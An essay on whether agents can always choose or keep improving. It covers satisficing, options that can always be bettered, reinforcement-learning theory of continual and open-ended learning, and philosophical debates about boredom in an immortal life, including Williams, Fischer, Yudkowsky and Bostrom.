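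Critics suspect that these people are really optimising. The man may value being free from constant small desires, and the hero may think great wealth would spoil his family. The objection is hardest to answer when there are no such trade-offs. *We Are Optimizers* sets out the critics' case that if one option is superior in every way, anything in favour of the worse option is a stronger reason to choose the better one. It also gives the reply that someone may agree 20% more is better, other things being equal, without agreeing that he has more *reason* to choose it. Anyone who assumes that a better option always gives a better reason has already assumed that satisficing is irrational.

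This reply shows that the critics need to argue for their assumption, but it doesn't give Moe a reason to take less. If he can have the larger amount as easily as the smaller one, it is better for him only if he has a use for the difference, and in that case choosing the smaller amount is puzzling. So the critics seem to be right about most cases in which there is a best option.

Maximisers are in a weaker position when there is no best option. If it is always irrational to choose an option when a better one is available, the owner of the EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving with age, will be irrational whatever she does, even if she never opens the bottle. It is more plausible that she may drink it after some reasonable time, although waiting another year would be better. She still has to decide how good is good enough, and the value of the wine doesn't settle this. Any reason she gave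 for waiting a hundred years would be a better reason for waiting two hundred. But she has a reason to set *some* limit, because otherwise she would never drink the wine.

Pollock later argued in *Against Optimality* that ordinary planning has the same problem. In his example, an office robot can take a document to either of two offices, and delivering it to the first is easier. But delivering it to the second office and then recharging the battery is worth more than just delivering it to the first. Delivering it to the first and then recharging is better still, and the robot could go on adding useful tasks to either plan. Pollock concluded that almost any plan has a competitor with a higher expected value, and that agents should look for ways to improve their overall plans instead of looking for an optimal plan.

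His argument shows that the robot can't choose well by considering small plans in isolation, but it leaves open whether there is a best plan for everything the robot might do before its parts wear out. If the robot could carry out only finitely many plans in that time, one of them would be at least as good as all the rest, though there might be far too many for it to find out which. The owner of the wine, by contrast, can't find a best option because there isn't one.

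### When waiting has a cost

In most real cases waiting has a drawback, and this can bring back a best option. Suppose an agent's condition at step *n* is worth 10 − 10/*n*, and each step taken subtracts 0.1. The net value at step *n* is then 10 − 10/*n* − 0.1*n*.

| Step *n* | Value before costs | Cost so far | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 8.89 | 0.9 | 7.99 |
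| 10 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 11 | 9.09 | 1.1 | 7.99 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 10 | −0.1 |

The best time to stop is after step 10. The tenth step adds about 0.11, slightly more than it takes away, while the eleventh would add only about 0.09. An agent that stops after step 10 could still improve its condition, but the improvement would not make up for the loss.

A risk of losing everything can have the same effect. Suppose EverBetter Wine is worth *n* after *n* years, but the bottle has a 5% chance of breaking each year. Its expected value is *n* × 0.95ⁿ, which rises to about 7.2 at 19 years, stays the same at 20 and then falls. The owner therefore has two equally good best options, which are to drink it after 19 years or after 20.

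Subtracting some value for each step gives the agent a reason to stop only if the amount subtracted eventually exceeds the gain. If every step adds 1 and subtracts 0.1, the agent still gains 0.9 each time and never has a reason to stop. A small deduction therefore works when the agent's gains eventually shrink below it, but not when they stay at 1.

### Creating a world when there is no best one

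An all-powerful God would not have to worry about broken bottles or the drawbacks of waiting. But if God could always create a better world than any given one, the same problem would arise as with EverBetter Wine. Leibniz thought God always has a reason for choosing and always chooses the best. He argued in the *Theodicy* (1710) that if there had been no best possible world, God would not have created any. Since there is a world, he concluded that it must be the best possible one.

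The philosopher William Rowe used a similar idea to argue against the existence of God. In *Can God Be Free?* (2004), he defended the principle that if someone creates a world when they could have created a better one, someone else could be morally better than they are. If a better world is always possible, then someone could be morally better than any creator, so no creator is perfect.

Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder had defended the opposite view in *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World* (1994). They imagine a creator called Jove who rules out the worlds that aren't good enough and uses a device to pick one of the rest at random. If his device picks world 777 and another creator's identical device picks the better world 999, the second creator is luckier than Jove but not morally better.

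This is convincing if both creators have the same standards. But another creator might have refused any world below number 1,000, and Rowe argued that a creator with higher standards would be better than Jove. Also, if there are infinitely many acceptable worlds, the device can't give them all the same chance without breaking the usual rules of probability. Arntzenius and colleagues show that an angel who believes God is equally likely to pick any of infinitely many planets can be led to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose him money.

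Jove would still have no best option if he used a randomising device to choose a world. Such a device could give the first acceptable world a chance of 1/2, the next a chance of 1/4, and so on. But a device that gave the same chances to the second world, the third, and so on would be better. If every world can be bettered, every such device can be improved in this way.

A defender of Jove can answer that nobody is at fault for failing to do the impossible. This is a good reply to the charge that he did wrong, but Rowe's principle is about whether someone could be *better* than Jove, and one person can be less good than another without doing wrong. The dispute therefore depends on whether higher standards would make a creator morally better when no standard is the highest. If so, a creator's goodness has no maximum, and a perfect creator is as impossible as a largest number. If not, Jove may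 be perfect even though his world isn't.

Leibniz's argument has a different weakness. Worlds can be ranked without contradiction so that each has a better one above it, just as every whole number has a larger one above it. The rule "choose the best" then selects no world, and Leibniz concluded that God would have had no reason to create anything. But if even a modest world is better than none, God would have had a reason to create one, just as the immortal has a reason to open her wine.

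## Can a learning agent go on improving without end?

The owner of the EverBetter Wine knows how good the wine will be after each year, but most agents have to learn by trial how good their options are. In reinforcement learning, the field behind the simulated learners that searched for food, at each step an agent is in some state, such as a square on a grid, and takes an action. It then gets a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its task is to find a policy that gets as much reward as possible over time.

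### When learning has to stop

In the standard textbook problem, a Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Suppose there are 10 states with 2 actions in each. A fixed policy picks one action for each state, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 fixed policies. At least one of them is optimal, and the agent couldn't do better by remembering earlier steps or choosing at random.

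A method called policy iteration finds an optimal policy without trying all 1,024. It first calculates how much reward the current policy will bring from each state. It then checks, in each state, whether another action would bring more if the agent took it once and followed the current policy afterwards. Wherever one would, the method switches the policy to that action, then repeats both steps. It stops when no change would help.

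Suppose a robot's battery is either low or full. Working earns a reward of 5 if the battery is full and 1 if it is low, and leaves the battery low either way. Charging earns nothing and leaves the battery full. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%.

| Policy | Value from a low battery | Value from a full battery |
|---|---|---|
| Always work | 10 | 14 |
| Charge when low, work when full | 23.7 | 26.3 |

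If the robot always works, a low battery is worth 10 and a full one is worth 14. Charging a low battery once would be worth 0.9 × 14 = 12.6, so the policy changes to charging when the battery is low. Under the new policy, a low battery is worth 23.7. Working once with a low battery would be worth only 1 + 0.9 × 23.7 = 22.3, and charging a full battery would not help either, so the method stops.

Poupart (2025) gives the general proof in a university lecture. Each new policy is at least as good as the last from every state, and better from at least one unless the last was already optimal. The method therefore never returns to a policy it has left unless that policy is optimal, as Tel Aviv University's *Convergence of Policy Iteration Algorithm* explains. Since there are only 1,024 policies, it must halt. According to lecture notes on the site RL Theory, the method also keeps permanently eliminating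 bad actions. Here it can eliminate at most 10, because there are 20 state-action pairs and each of the 10 states has at least one optimal action.

It is harder to say how long this takes. For two actions and *n* states, *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (2013) proves an upper bound on the number of rounds proportional to 2ⁿ/*n* for the usual version of the method. If chance plays no part, a long-standing conjecture is that the number of rounds never exceeds the number of available moves, which would be 20 in this case. *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2025) constructs problems that come closer to this limit than one might expect. One has 20 states and 155 moves, and takes 82 rounds.

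Policy iteration starts with full knowledge of the rules, whereas a learning agent has to estimate them from experience. Its estimates may keep getting more accurate forever, but once they are accurate enough to identify the best policy, further accuracy doesn't increase its reward. The robot then alternates between charging and working for as long as it runs. Like the man who looks at the sea every morning, it is active but has stopped improving.

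### Learning as adaptation

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) accept this mathematics but think it has narrowed the field's idea of learning. Researchers tend to design agents that find a solution and then stop. A program learning Go, for example, is supposed to practice until it plays perfectly, and then it has no more to learn. Abel and colleagues call this view a dogma and propose treating learning as adaptation instead.

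They cite the field's main textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in support. It says that an agent with the goal of maximising reward is always trying to get more, but may never reach the maximum. Fichte made a similar distinction between reaching perfection and approaching it.

But the paper moves quickly from agents that adapt to agents that "continually improve", and an agent can adapt without improving. A sailor who trims her sails whenever the wind shifts adapts all day, but her boat may go no faster in the evening than in the morning. The paper leaves open how to measure progress when an agent can't find an optimal solution.

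### Agents that never settle

A more exact account of endless learning had appeared a year earlier. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, call a problem continual if the best agents never stop learning. To define "stop", they first choose a set of base policies, called a basis, such as all the possible settings of a particular neural network. A learning agent switches between members of the basis as its experience grows. If *h* is its history so far, the agent λ can stop if, for some *h* that might occur, there is a member *b* of the basis such that

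λ(*hh*′) = *b*(*hh*′) for every continuation *h*′ that might occur.

*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) restates this in plain words: an agent stops learning if it eventually adopts one of the base behaviours permanently.

Suppose there is food behind one of two doors, and a robot opens one door at each step. The food has a 10% chance of moving to the other door before each new step. The basis has two policies, "always open the left door" and "always open the right door", and each finds food half the time. The best agent stays with a door while it finds food there and switches whenever it finds none. After its first try, it succeeds 90% of the time. It never settles on either policy in the basis, so the problem is continual.

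If we add a third member to the basis, "keep to a door that had food, otherwise change", the robot behaves exactly as before. But it has now followed a single base policy from the start, so the problem is no longer continual. Abel and colleagues prove that almost any continual problem stops being continual if we change the basis in this way. They reply that designers can't choose just any basis, because memory and computing power are limited. This is a fair answer for an engineer training a particular network, but whether an agent is still learning then depends partly on how we describe it, just as listening to music can be described as a process or as a complete activity.

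Abel and colleagues also tested two learning programs in ten simulated worlds with different walls and rewards. At each step, the world had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching to another, and the programs could detect their position but not which world they were in. Both kept running estimates of each action's value. One always moved its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. In the other, this fraction shrank towards zero, so the program eventually stopped responding to experience. Over 250 runs, the program that kept adjusting earned more reward on average. The researchers call this unsurprising, since a policy that suits one world may fail in the next.

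*Position* (2026) argues that programs in practical use should learn in this way. It criticizes periodic retraining, which treats a program's working life as a series of separate problems and stops learning after each. It also counts a program as learning continually if it sets the size of its own adjustments and never shrinks them to zero. But a program can fail to settle just because it adjusts too much to chance results. If a slot machine pays out half the time and a program moves its estimate of that rate a tenth of the way towards each result, the estimate will wobble around a half for ever without getting more accurate.

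### Adapting for ever at the same level

The robot at the two doors shows that an agent can go on learning, in this sense, without getting better. It succeeds 90% of the time on both its second try and its millionth. No agent could do better, because nobody can foresee when the food will move. If the chance of the food moving gradually rose from 10% to 30%, the robot would adapt as promptly as before but succeed only 70% of the time.

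The definition by Abel and colleagues even assumes an upper limit on performance, which they measure on a scale between two fixed numbers. The best agents are those that no other available agent outperforms. So there can still be a best agent, but it keeps changing its policy rather than settling on one. Hobbes's felicity was a similar kind of highest good, since it consisted in moving from one thing to the next.

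The definition counts a problem as continual if none of its best agents ever stops learning. This has an odd result if there is no best agent, just as there is no best year to open a wine that keeps improving. The condition is then trivially true, and the problem counts as continual whatever the agents do.

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, also object that a continual learner might switch forever among a few policies and never produce anything new. In the experiment with ten worlds, a program with a good memory could learn the best policy for each one. From then on it would only have to recognise which world it was in and switch to the right policy, and most people would say that it had finished learning.

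### Adaptation without a ranking

Evolution seems to offer a kind of adaptation that does produce new things. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, complain that critics of the "solution" picture never say what adaptation is. In their own account, two processes drive it. One improves the answer to a known problem, as when natural selection makes a wing more efficient. The other is a search for novelty with no objective. Organisms escape competition by moving into new niches, where they change their surroundings and open up niches for others. They only have to be good enough to survive and reproduce, not the best at anything.

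Hamidi and Deacon infer that the outcomes have no complete ranking. They think grass and grasshoppers live so differently that there is no fact about which is better. If so, no single numerical reward could represent what evolution achieves, because any two numbers can be ranked.

This inference is weak as a claim about agents. A grasshopper may prefer one leaf to another even if nobody can rank grasshoppers against grass. Survival also gives a crude ranking of every pair of outcomes, in which surviving is better than dying and any two ways of surviving are equal. The inference is also a problem for anyone who hopes for endless improvement. If the products of evolution can't be ranked, a new species adds to the variety of life, but we can't call it an advance on the old ones. We can speak of improvement only within a niche, just as we could score the potter's bowls only by one standard at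 a time.

Hamidi and Deacon have a better argument about single agents, which often have to stay within a limit while they pursue something else. Suppose an animal gets 10 units of food from a day of foraging but runs a 2% risk of being eaten, while a day of rest brings no food and no risk. Its goal is to get as much food as possible while keeping its average risk to at most 1% a day. It can do this by foraging on a random half of its days, which brings an average of 5 units a day. No single reward makes this the only best policy. If each unit of risk cancels a fixed amount of food, foraging is always better than resting, always worse, or always equally good. But the animal still has a best policy, so giving up the single reward doesn't by itself make improvement endless.

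### New to whom?

Sigaud and colleagues base their own definition of open-endedness on novelty. An observer considers a process open-ended if, after any time *t*, it will at some point produce something new to that observer. Such a process must produce infinitely many different things, because there is always another to come.

They mention two simple cases. A program might set itself the goal of counting to 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. A robot might aim at higher and higher speeds that approach its top speed. If the top speed is 10 metres per second and the *n*th target is 10 − 10/*n*, every target is new to an observer who can tell any two speeds apart, but an observer who notices only differences of at least a tenth of a metre per second will find no more than a hundred of them new.

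Sigaud and colleagues think both cases are too easy. They suggest relying on more demanding observers or requiring an endless supply of new *kinds* of goal. They admit that an agent can meet their definition without performing any better. To test an agent, they propose counting the new goals it discovers or masters and extrapolating. If the count levels off, the agent isn't open-ended. But if the count is still rising slowly after ten years, it may keep rising forever or stop the following year.

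Novelty can also be worthless. A screen of random dots almost never shows the same picture twice, but after a few minutes there is nothing more to learn from it. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, therefore require a system's products to be learnable as well as novel. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be an observer's average error in predicting product *T* after seeing the first *t* products. The two conditions are:

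- Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later *T*′ for which ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- Learnability: whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*).

Both hold, for example, if the error is always *T* − *t*:

| Products seen | Error on product 10 | Error on product 20 | Error on product 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| 9 | 1 | 11 | 21 |

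The errors rise along each row, so there is always something more surprising to come, and fall down each column, so having seen more makes prediction easier. Hughes and colleagues compare this to a physics student who knows only Newton. She would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but learning each makes the next easier to follow. The random dots fail the first condition, because once the observer has learnt that every picture is equally likely, no later picture is harder to predict than the next one. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails the second, because the earlier channels don't help predict the later ones.

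Whether an agent counts as improving without end still depends on the observer. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, kept finding strategies that surprised experts, and the experts improved by studying them. But someone who already knew how to play perfectly would find nothing new in its successor, AlphaZero.

Hughes and colleagues also say that some systems can be open-ended for only a limited time. Their example is AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, because the tasks were not rich enough and its neural network was too small. Hughes and colleagues expect the same of POET, a program that evolves obstacle courses together with agents that cross them, once its agents can cope with every terrain it can generate. They also judged in 2024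 that language models trained on a fixed set of data were not open-ended, since an observer could eventually learn what to expect from them. But they noted that developers keep retraining these models on new data, so the set isn't really fixed.

A system can meet both conditions without getting better at anything useful. An office manager might design more and more elaborate forms, each based on the one before. New staff would find every form surprising, and studying the old ones would help them with the next, but the office would run no better. Even a system that really improves can have large gaps in its abilities. Hughes and colleagues report that other researchers found strategies, simple enough for amateurs to learn, that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero.

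### Information that keeps paying

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that novelty and learnability don't tell us whether an agent can improve. They study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler at a row of slot machines. They ask how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given average reward ρ, and call this amount the *bit-equivalent* of ρ:

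B(ρ) = inf I(θ; *A*), over all ways of choosing *A* with an expected reward of at least ρ

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, *A* is the agent's choice, and I(θ; *A*) measures how much information the choice contains about those facts. The "inf" is the greatest lower bound, the counterpart of a least upper bound.

Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any one of 1,024 slot machines, so no level of reward can require more than 10 bits of information. Once the gambler knows the best machine, she may go on learning about the others, but what she learns is useless to her.

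Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if there is an agent for which the average bit-equivalent over its first *T* choices grows at least in proportion to *T*. An environment can have infinitely many options without being open-ended. If a gambler has infinitely many slot machines to choose from and can't learn about one by playing another, the average can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of *T*, which is about 10 bits after a thousand tries and 20 after a million.

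They then describe an environment that does qualify, the "insatiable" bandit. It works like an endless row of switches, each of which changes the reward by a certain amount. These amounts follow a bell curve centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so about 16% of the switches increase the reward. The agent may turn on any finite number at each step, and it sees only the total, with random noise added. Knowing exactly what the first 12 switches do is worth about 1 unit of reward per step on average, and knowing the first 1,200 is worth about 100.

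An agent that only tries the first 1,000 switches can use at most 1,000 bits. Thompson sampling, a popular method, instead considers every switch. It draws a plausible value for each one, given the evidence so far, and then acts as if those values were correct. Infinitely many untested switches get positive values, so it has no best choice. Restricting the method to a large finite group doesn't solve the problem, because the untested switches it turns on lose 1 unit each on average, and the expected loss grows without limit as the group gets larger. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent can succeed if it starts with a small group of switches and enlarges the group at a suitable pace.

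Unlike the other definitions, this one guarantees improvement. If an agent's reward never rose above a level it could reach with a fixed amount of information, its average bit-equivalent would stop growing. But the improvement may be tiny. In another version of the problem, the reward is always 0 or 1, and the chance of getting 1 is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), where *x* is the total from the switches. The chance is 99.3% when *x* is 5 and 99.995% when *x* is 10. Zhu and Van Roy prove that this version is open-ended too. An agent can keep learning useful things at a steady rate forever, although once it succeeds 99% of the time, it has less than one percentage point left to gain.

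The definition applies only to bandits, where choices don't affect later options and the environment stays the same, so it can't yet be applied to the robot at the two doors. Zhu and Van Roy say that extending it to changing environments is an important next step. Their successful agent also needs a schedule, fixed in advance, for enlarging its group of switches, and room to store what it learns about more and more of them. Above all, it needs the row of switches to be endless, because with a finite number it would eventually know which ones to turn on. It would then be in the same position as the robot that had worked out when to charge its battery.

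## Would an endless life run out of new things worth doing?

Even with an endless row of switches, an agent might get tired of turning them on. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that anyone who lived forever would eventually get tired of everything. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), he discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. She took an elixir of life and has been 42 for three hundred years. She is bored, cold and indifferent, and in the end she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

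### Williams's dilemma

Williams's argument depends on what he calls categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living. A man may want to avoid toothache for as long as he lives, but that desire gives him no reason to stay alive, because death would also prevent toothache. If he also wants to finish a novel, he has a reason to stay alive until he finishes it.

IEET, an institute that studies new technologies, sets out the argument roughly like this:

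1. A life is worth living only if the person has categorical desires.
2. An immortal would exhaust her categorical desires and become bored and apathetic.
3. So an immortal life would not be worth living.

Williams supports step 2 with a dilemma. In the first case, the immortal's character stays the same, so after enough centuries everything that could happen and mean something to a person with her tastes will already have happened to her. Schopenhauer expected boredom after every satisfied desire, but Williams allowed that boredom might take a long time to set in.

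Suppose instead that her character changes. A woman who lives for her garden and her friends might avoid boredom by losing interest in both and coming to love accountancy, then warfare, then silence. Williams thought a person could have reason to want an endless life only if she would clearly be the one living it and it suited the aims she has now. The gardener may doubt that she and the later woman who loves silence are the same person. Even if they are, the gardener has little reason to look forward to that life.

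Some argue that we have no reason to want a future in which our characters have changed. But characters change in ordinary lives too. A boy of eight who wants to drive trains may be a judge at sixty, and few people would say he had no reason to want to grow up. This is a good reply if each change makes sense to the person going through it. Over a million years, though, nothing of a person's original character may remain. She could have a reason at every stage to want the next one, but no reason now to want the stage a million years away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, described his own wish to live forever similarly in 2009. He wanted to live one more day, and expected to want the same the day after.

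### Pleasures that people can repeat

John Martin Fischer replied to the other half of the dilemma in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994). He agreed with Williams that some pleasures exhaust themselves. A woman who climbs a mountain to prove she can overcome her fear of heights has no need to climb it again. But Fischer thought other pleasures, such as music, food, sex and prayer, are repeatable. Someone who ate lobster every night would soon be sick of it, but he might enjoy it every autumn for as long as he lived. So even an immortal whose character never changed could have an enjoyable life if she spaced her pleasures well.

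Fischer's reply casts doubt on the claim that an endless life *must* be boring. It gives weaker support for predicting that such a life would not be boring, because people have tested repeatable pleasures only within a normal human lifespan. It is also unclear whether these pleasures give anyone a categorical desire. A man may enjoy lobster whenever he has it without thinking it worth staying alive for, although a life full of such pleasures might be.

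Some categorical desires may never run out. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works, and reports that other philosophers have suggested love and friendship. In *Immortality and Boredom* (2014), Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin distinguish several kinds of immortality and boredom, and argue that an immortal life need not be boring in the ways they consider. They also distinguish self-focused desires, such as a grandmother's desire to enjoy a biscuit, from other-focused ones, such as her desire for her grandson to enjoy one. She could get tired of biscuits and still want him to have his, so she would still have something to want even if she ran out of new experiences for herself.

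According to IEET, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler has a different objection, that Williams's arguments and examples are not really about immortality. If they are convincing, they apply more widely. A man of fifty who has lost interest in his work and family has the same problem as Elina Makropulos, after far fewer years. So a long life may give boredom more time to set in without causing it.

Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's view. Some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. The bet is worse for someone who could never die, because they would be staking everything on not getting bored. Elina can stop taking the elixir, so she can try a few more centuries and lose little if they disappoint her.

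Other philosophers have argued that an endless life would not be a human life, because human lives are finite by nature. Tsuruta, in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered*, rejects this and concludes that an immortal life can be desirable. Even if it weren't human, it might still be good for the person living it. Burley (2009), in *Immortality and Meaning*, thinks that neither Williams nor his critics have firm grounds for their claims, and suspects that the debate doesn't yet rest on coherent concepts. Imagination is unlikely to settle the debate, because someone who tries to picture ten thousand years usually pictures a few ordinary days and assumes many more like them.

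### How many states can a mind have?

Whatever its psychology, a mind that never stops must eventually repeat itself if its memory stays a fixed size. Each bit of memory can be either 0 or 1, so a mind with *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible states. A mind with 3 bits, for example, has 2³ = 8 states, so by its ninth step at the latest it must return to a state it has been in before.

An endless life may take a very long time to run out of new things worth doing. A mind with just 300 bits of memory, less than this paragraph would need, has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If the mind entered a new state every second, it could go on for more than 10⁸² years without repeating one. Most of these states would be meaningless noise, but if just one in 10⁵⁰ were worth being in, there would still be about 2 × 10⁴⁰ worthwhile states.

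A mind can return to an earlier state without then repeating the same cycle forever. For example, it could alternate between two states, A and B, but stay in A one step longer each time: AB, AAB, AAAB and so on. It would need something outside itself to keep count, because the number of As would eventually exceed what a fixed memory can track. If the mind and everything that affects it together have finitely many states, and each combined state determines the next, the whole history will eventually repeat forever.

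The physicist Jacob Bekenstein gave a reason in 1981 to think that memory has a limit in any bounded region. He considered what would happen if an object fell into a black hole. If the object held too much information for its size and energy, its fall would break an extended form of the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total disorder never decreases. According to Bekenstein, an object with energy *E* that fits inside a sphere of radius *R* can therefore hold at most

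2π*RE* / (ħ*c* ln 2) bits

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, *c* is the speed of light and ln 2 is about 0.693. For one kilogram of matter inside a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. Adding energy raises the limit, but with enough energy the object would collapse into a black hole. A black hole's capacity depends on its surface area, so a sphere of that size could never hold more than about 1.7 × 10⁶⁸ bits. These limits come from theory, and nobody has come close to testing them directly.

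A mind that kept growing could avoid repetition, and it would hardly have to grow at all, because each extra bit doubles the number of states. To remember something from every step, it would have to grow much faster:

| Steps so far | Bits needed for every state to be new | Bits needed to keep one bit from each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 |
| 10³⁰ | 100 | 10³⁰ |

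In either case, it would eventually outgrow any bounded region. If the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, as most cosmologists expect, the region anyone can ever reach is bounded.

### Repetition that nobody notices

An agent that returns to *exactly* the same state can't know that it has been there before. If it remembered the first time, it would have a memory that it didn't have then, so its state would be different. The repetition in the counting argument therefore can't bore anyone. People get bored when an experience resembles ones they remember, such as a train journey they have already made forty times.

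Forgetting might keep an immortal from getting bored, but it can also keep him from making progress. Suppose a man watches the same thriller every ten years and has always forgotten who did it. If the value of an evening depends only on how it feels, he loses nothing. Now suppose a mathematician proves the same theorem every ten years and forgets it each time. He enjoys the discovery each time, but after a century he knows no more than he did after a decade.

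Forgetting also brings back the second half of Williams's dilemma. If the mathematician forgot his wife, his language and everything he cared about along with the theorem, it would be doubtful whether the person who proved it next was still him. But he doesn't need to forget that much. A person who has forgotten the plot of a novel can enjoy it again and still remember who she is.

Someone could reasonably mind a repetition she would never notice. A woman who learnt that she had already lived through this same century a thousand times might be dismayed, although nothing in it felt stale. She would have no reason to complain if she had only wanted a pleasant century, but she would if she had thought she was making progress, because she would have been wrong about that.

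### Yudkowsky on using up fun

Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays in 2008 and 2009 on whether people in a much better future would run out of things to enjoy, a subject he called Fun Theory. The overview *Fun Theory* explains that the subject matters partly because people often use the prospect of endless boredom to argue against extending human life.

*Complex Novelty* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who exists as a computer program and can edit his own mind. Peer has written comic operas, studied the brain for 67 years and contributed to group theory, a branch of mathematics. Now he makes table legs. He has made 162,329 and has altered himself so that he can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Yudkowsky found this horrifying. He thought that the last table leg taught Peer nothing new, and that a mind which changes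 so little is hardly experiencing time.

Yudkowsky accepted that learning uses up fun. Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube for the first time discovers that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest almost undisturbed. A second cube may still be difficult, but she can't discover that again. If people learn faster as they get cleverer, they would seem to run out of fun sooner, but they also become able to do things that used to be impossible. A chimpanzee can't understand the cube, so it can't get bored with it.

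Yudkowsky thought that the number of problems between the trivial and the impossible would grow quickly as minds got larger, though more slowly than the number of all problems a mind could represent. As a very low estimate, he considered growth in proportion to the square of a mind's size. If a mind of *n* bits had *n*² such problems, a mind of 10¹⁵ bits would have 10³⁰, enough for one every second for about 3 × 10²² years. A mind that stayed the same size would still finish them eventually.

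Yudkowsky used the Busy Beaver numbers to suggest that deep insights never run out. Each number is the longest that the simplest kind of computer program, with a given number of internal states and a blank memory at the start, can run before it stops. For one, two, three and four states, the longest runs take 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. For five states the answer is 47,176,870, which mathematicians suspected when he wrote and an online collaboration proved in 2024. No single program can calculate all these numbers. Yudkowsky inferred that each larger size might contain a new and interesting kind of behaviour, so an agent with infinite time could keep learning things that its earlier insights didn't cover.

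He rightly called this suggestive but not conclusive. The result shows that no single fixed method will ever be enough, but the next method might not be interesting. Also, even if there were always another proof, a mind with a fixed memory could understand only finitely many of them.

How fast an agent has to grow depends on how much improvement it demands. In another essay, Yudkowsky supposed that the value of a life increases with the cube of brain size, and that people want their lives to get 2% better every year. Their brains would have to grow tenfold about every 350 years. Even a brain that started as a single atom would need all 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe after about 28,000 years. An agent content with the same fixed gain each year could last far longer. People might demand a percentage because they judge many differences in proportion. For example, someone who can only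 just tell 102 grams from 100 needs about 1,020 to notice a difference from 1,000. But this is a fact about perception, and people don't have to judge the value of their lives the same way.

Yudkowsky also thought that novelty matters for its own sake, not just as a way to find something better. He didn't mean every kind of novelty, since nobody needs a new way to breathe, and changing the colour of a few pixels in a video game doesn't make it a new game. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that this might be Yudkowsky's own idea of boredom and not a general human one, since many people are happy to go on succeeding in the same way year after year. Plenty of people, for example, have bowled every Thursday for forty years. They may be learning more than a spectator can see, but even if they aren't, it would be odd to say they had wasted their time.

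### Interest, purpose and meaning in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a future in which artificial intelligence has solved people's practical problems and can do almost everything better than they can. People can change their minds and bodies as they like. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom regards the loss of paid work as a fairly superficial problem, because people could develop a culture of leisure, with sport, conversation and the arts. He is more concerned with what he calls deep redundancy, in which even efforts at self-improvement become unnecessary. Tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept, and brain editing could give them knowledge without study.

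Bostrom treats interest, fulfilment, purpose and meaning as separate, so an activity can have some of them without the others. Suppose a woman in the future he describes goes on a treasure hunt that an AI has designed for her. The hunt may be interesting because she can't guess the next clue, and fulfilling because it uses all her abilities. It gives her what Bostrom calls an artificial purpose, since the AI set the task only to give her something to do. She may still doubt that it has any meaning, because nobody would be worse off if she stayed at home.

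A bored person in this future could also have her boredom removed, as Peer in effect did, but this wouldn't make her life more interesting. *Book review*, another review of Bostrom's book, notes that he spends many pages on whether very long lives and enormous populations would exhaust what is interesting. The reviewer finished those pages unsure what kind of interestingness was worth wanting.

Bostrom discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's view that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. People whose efforts made no difference couldn't meet that condition. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and he defends a theory of meaning on which this can be enough. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but objects that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. He adds that Bostrom doesn't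 explain how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure and beauty, so readers can't tell whether the exchange would be worth it.

Hanson, in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, doubts that Bostrom is asking about the right people, because he expects people in such a future to have values quite unlike those of a present-day Western academic. He points out that Bostrom says little about honour or having countless descendants, both of which mattered greatly in many past societies. This is a fair complaint about Bostrom's book as a forecast, but a weaker one about it as a study of what people value now. It also raises Williams's concern again, since a person whose values had changed completely might have avoided running out of things worth doing only by ceasing to care about her original aims.

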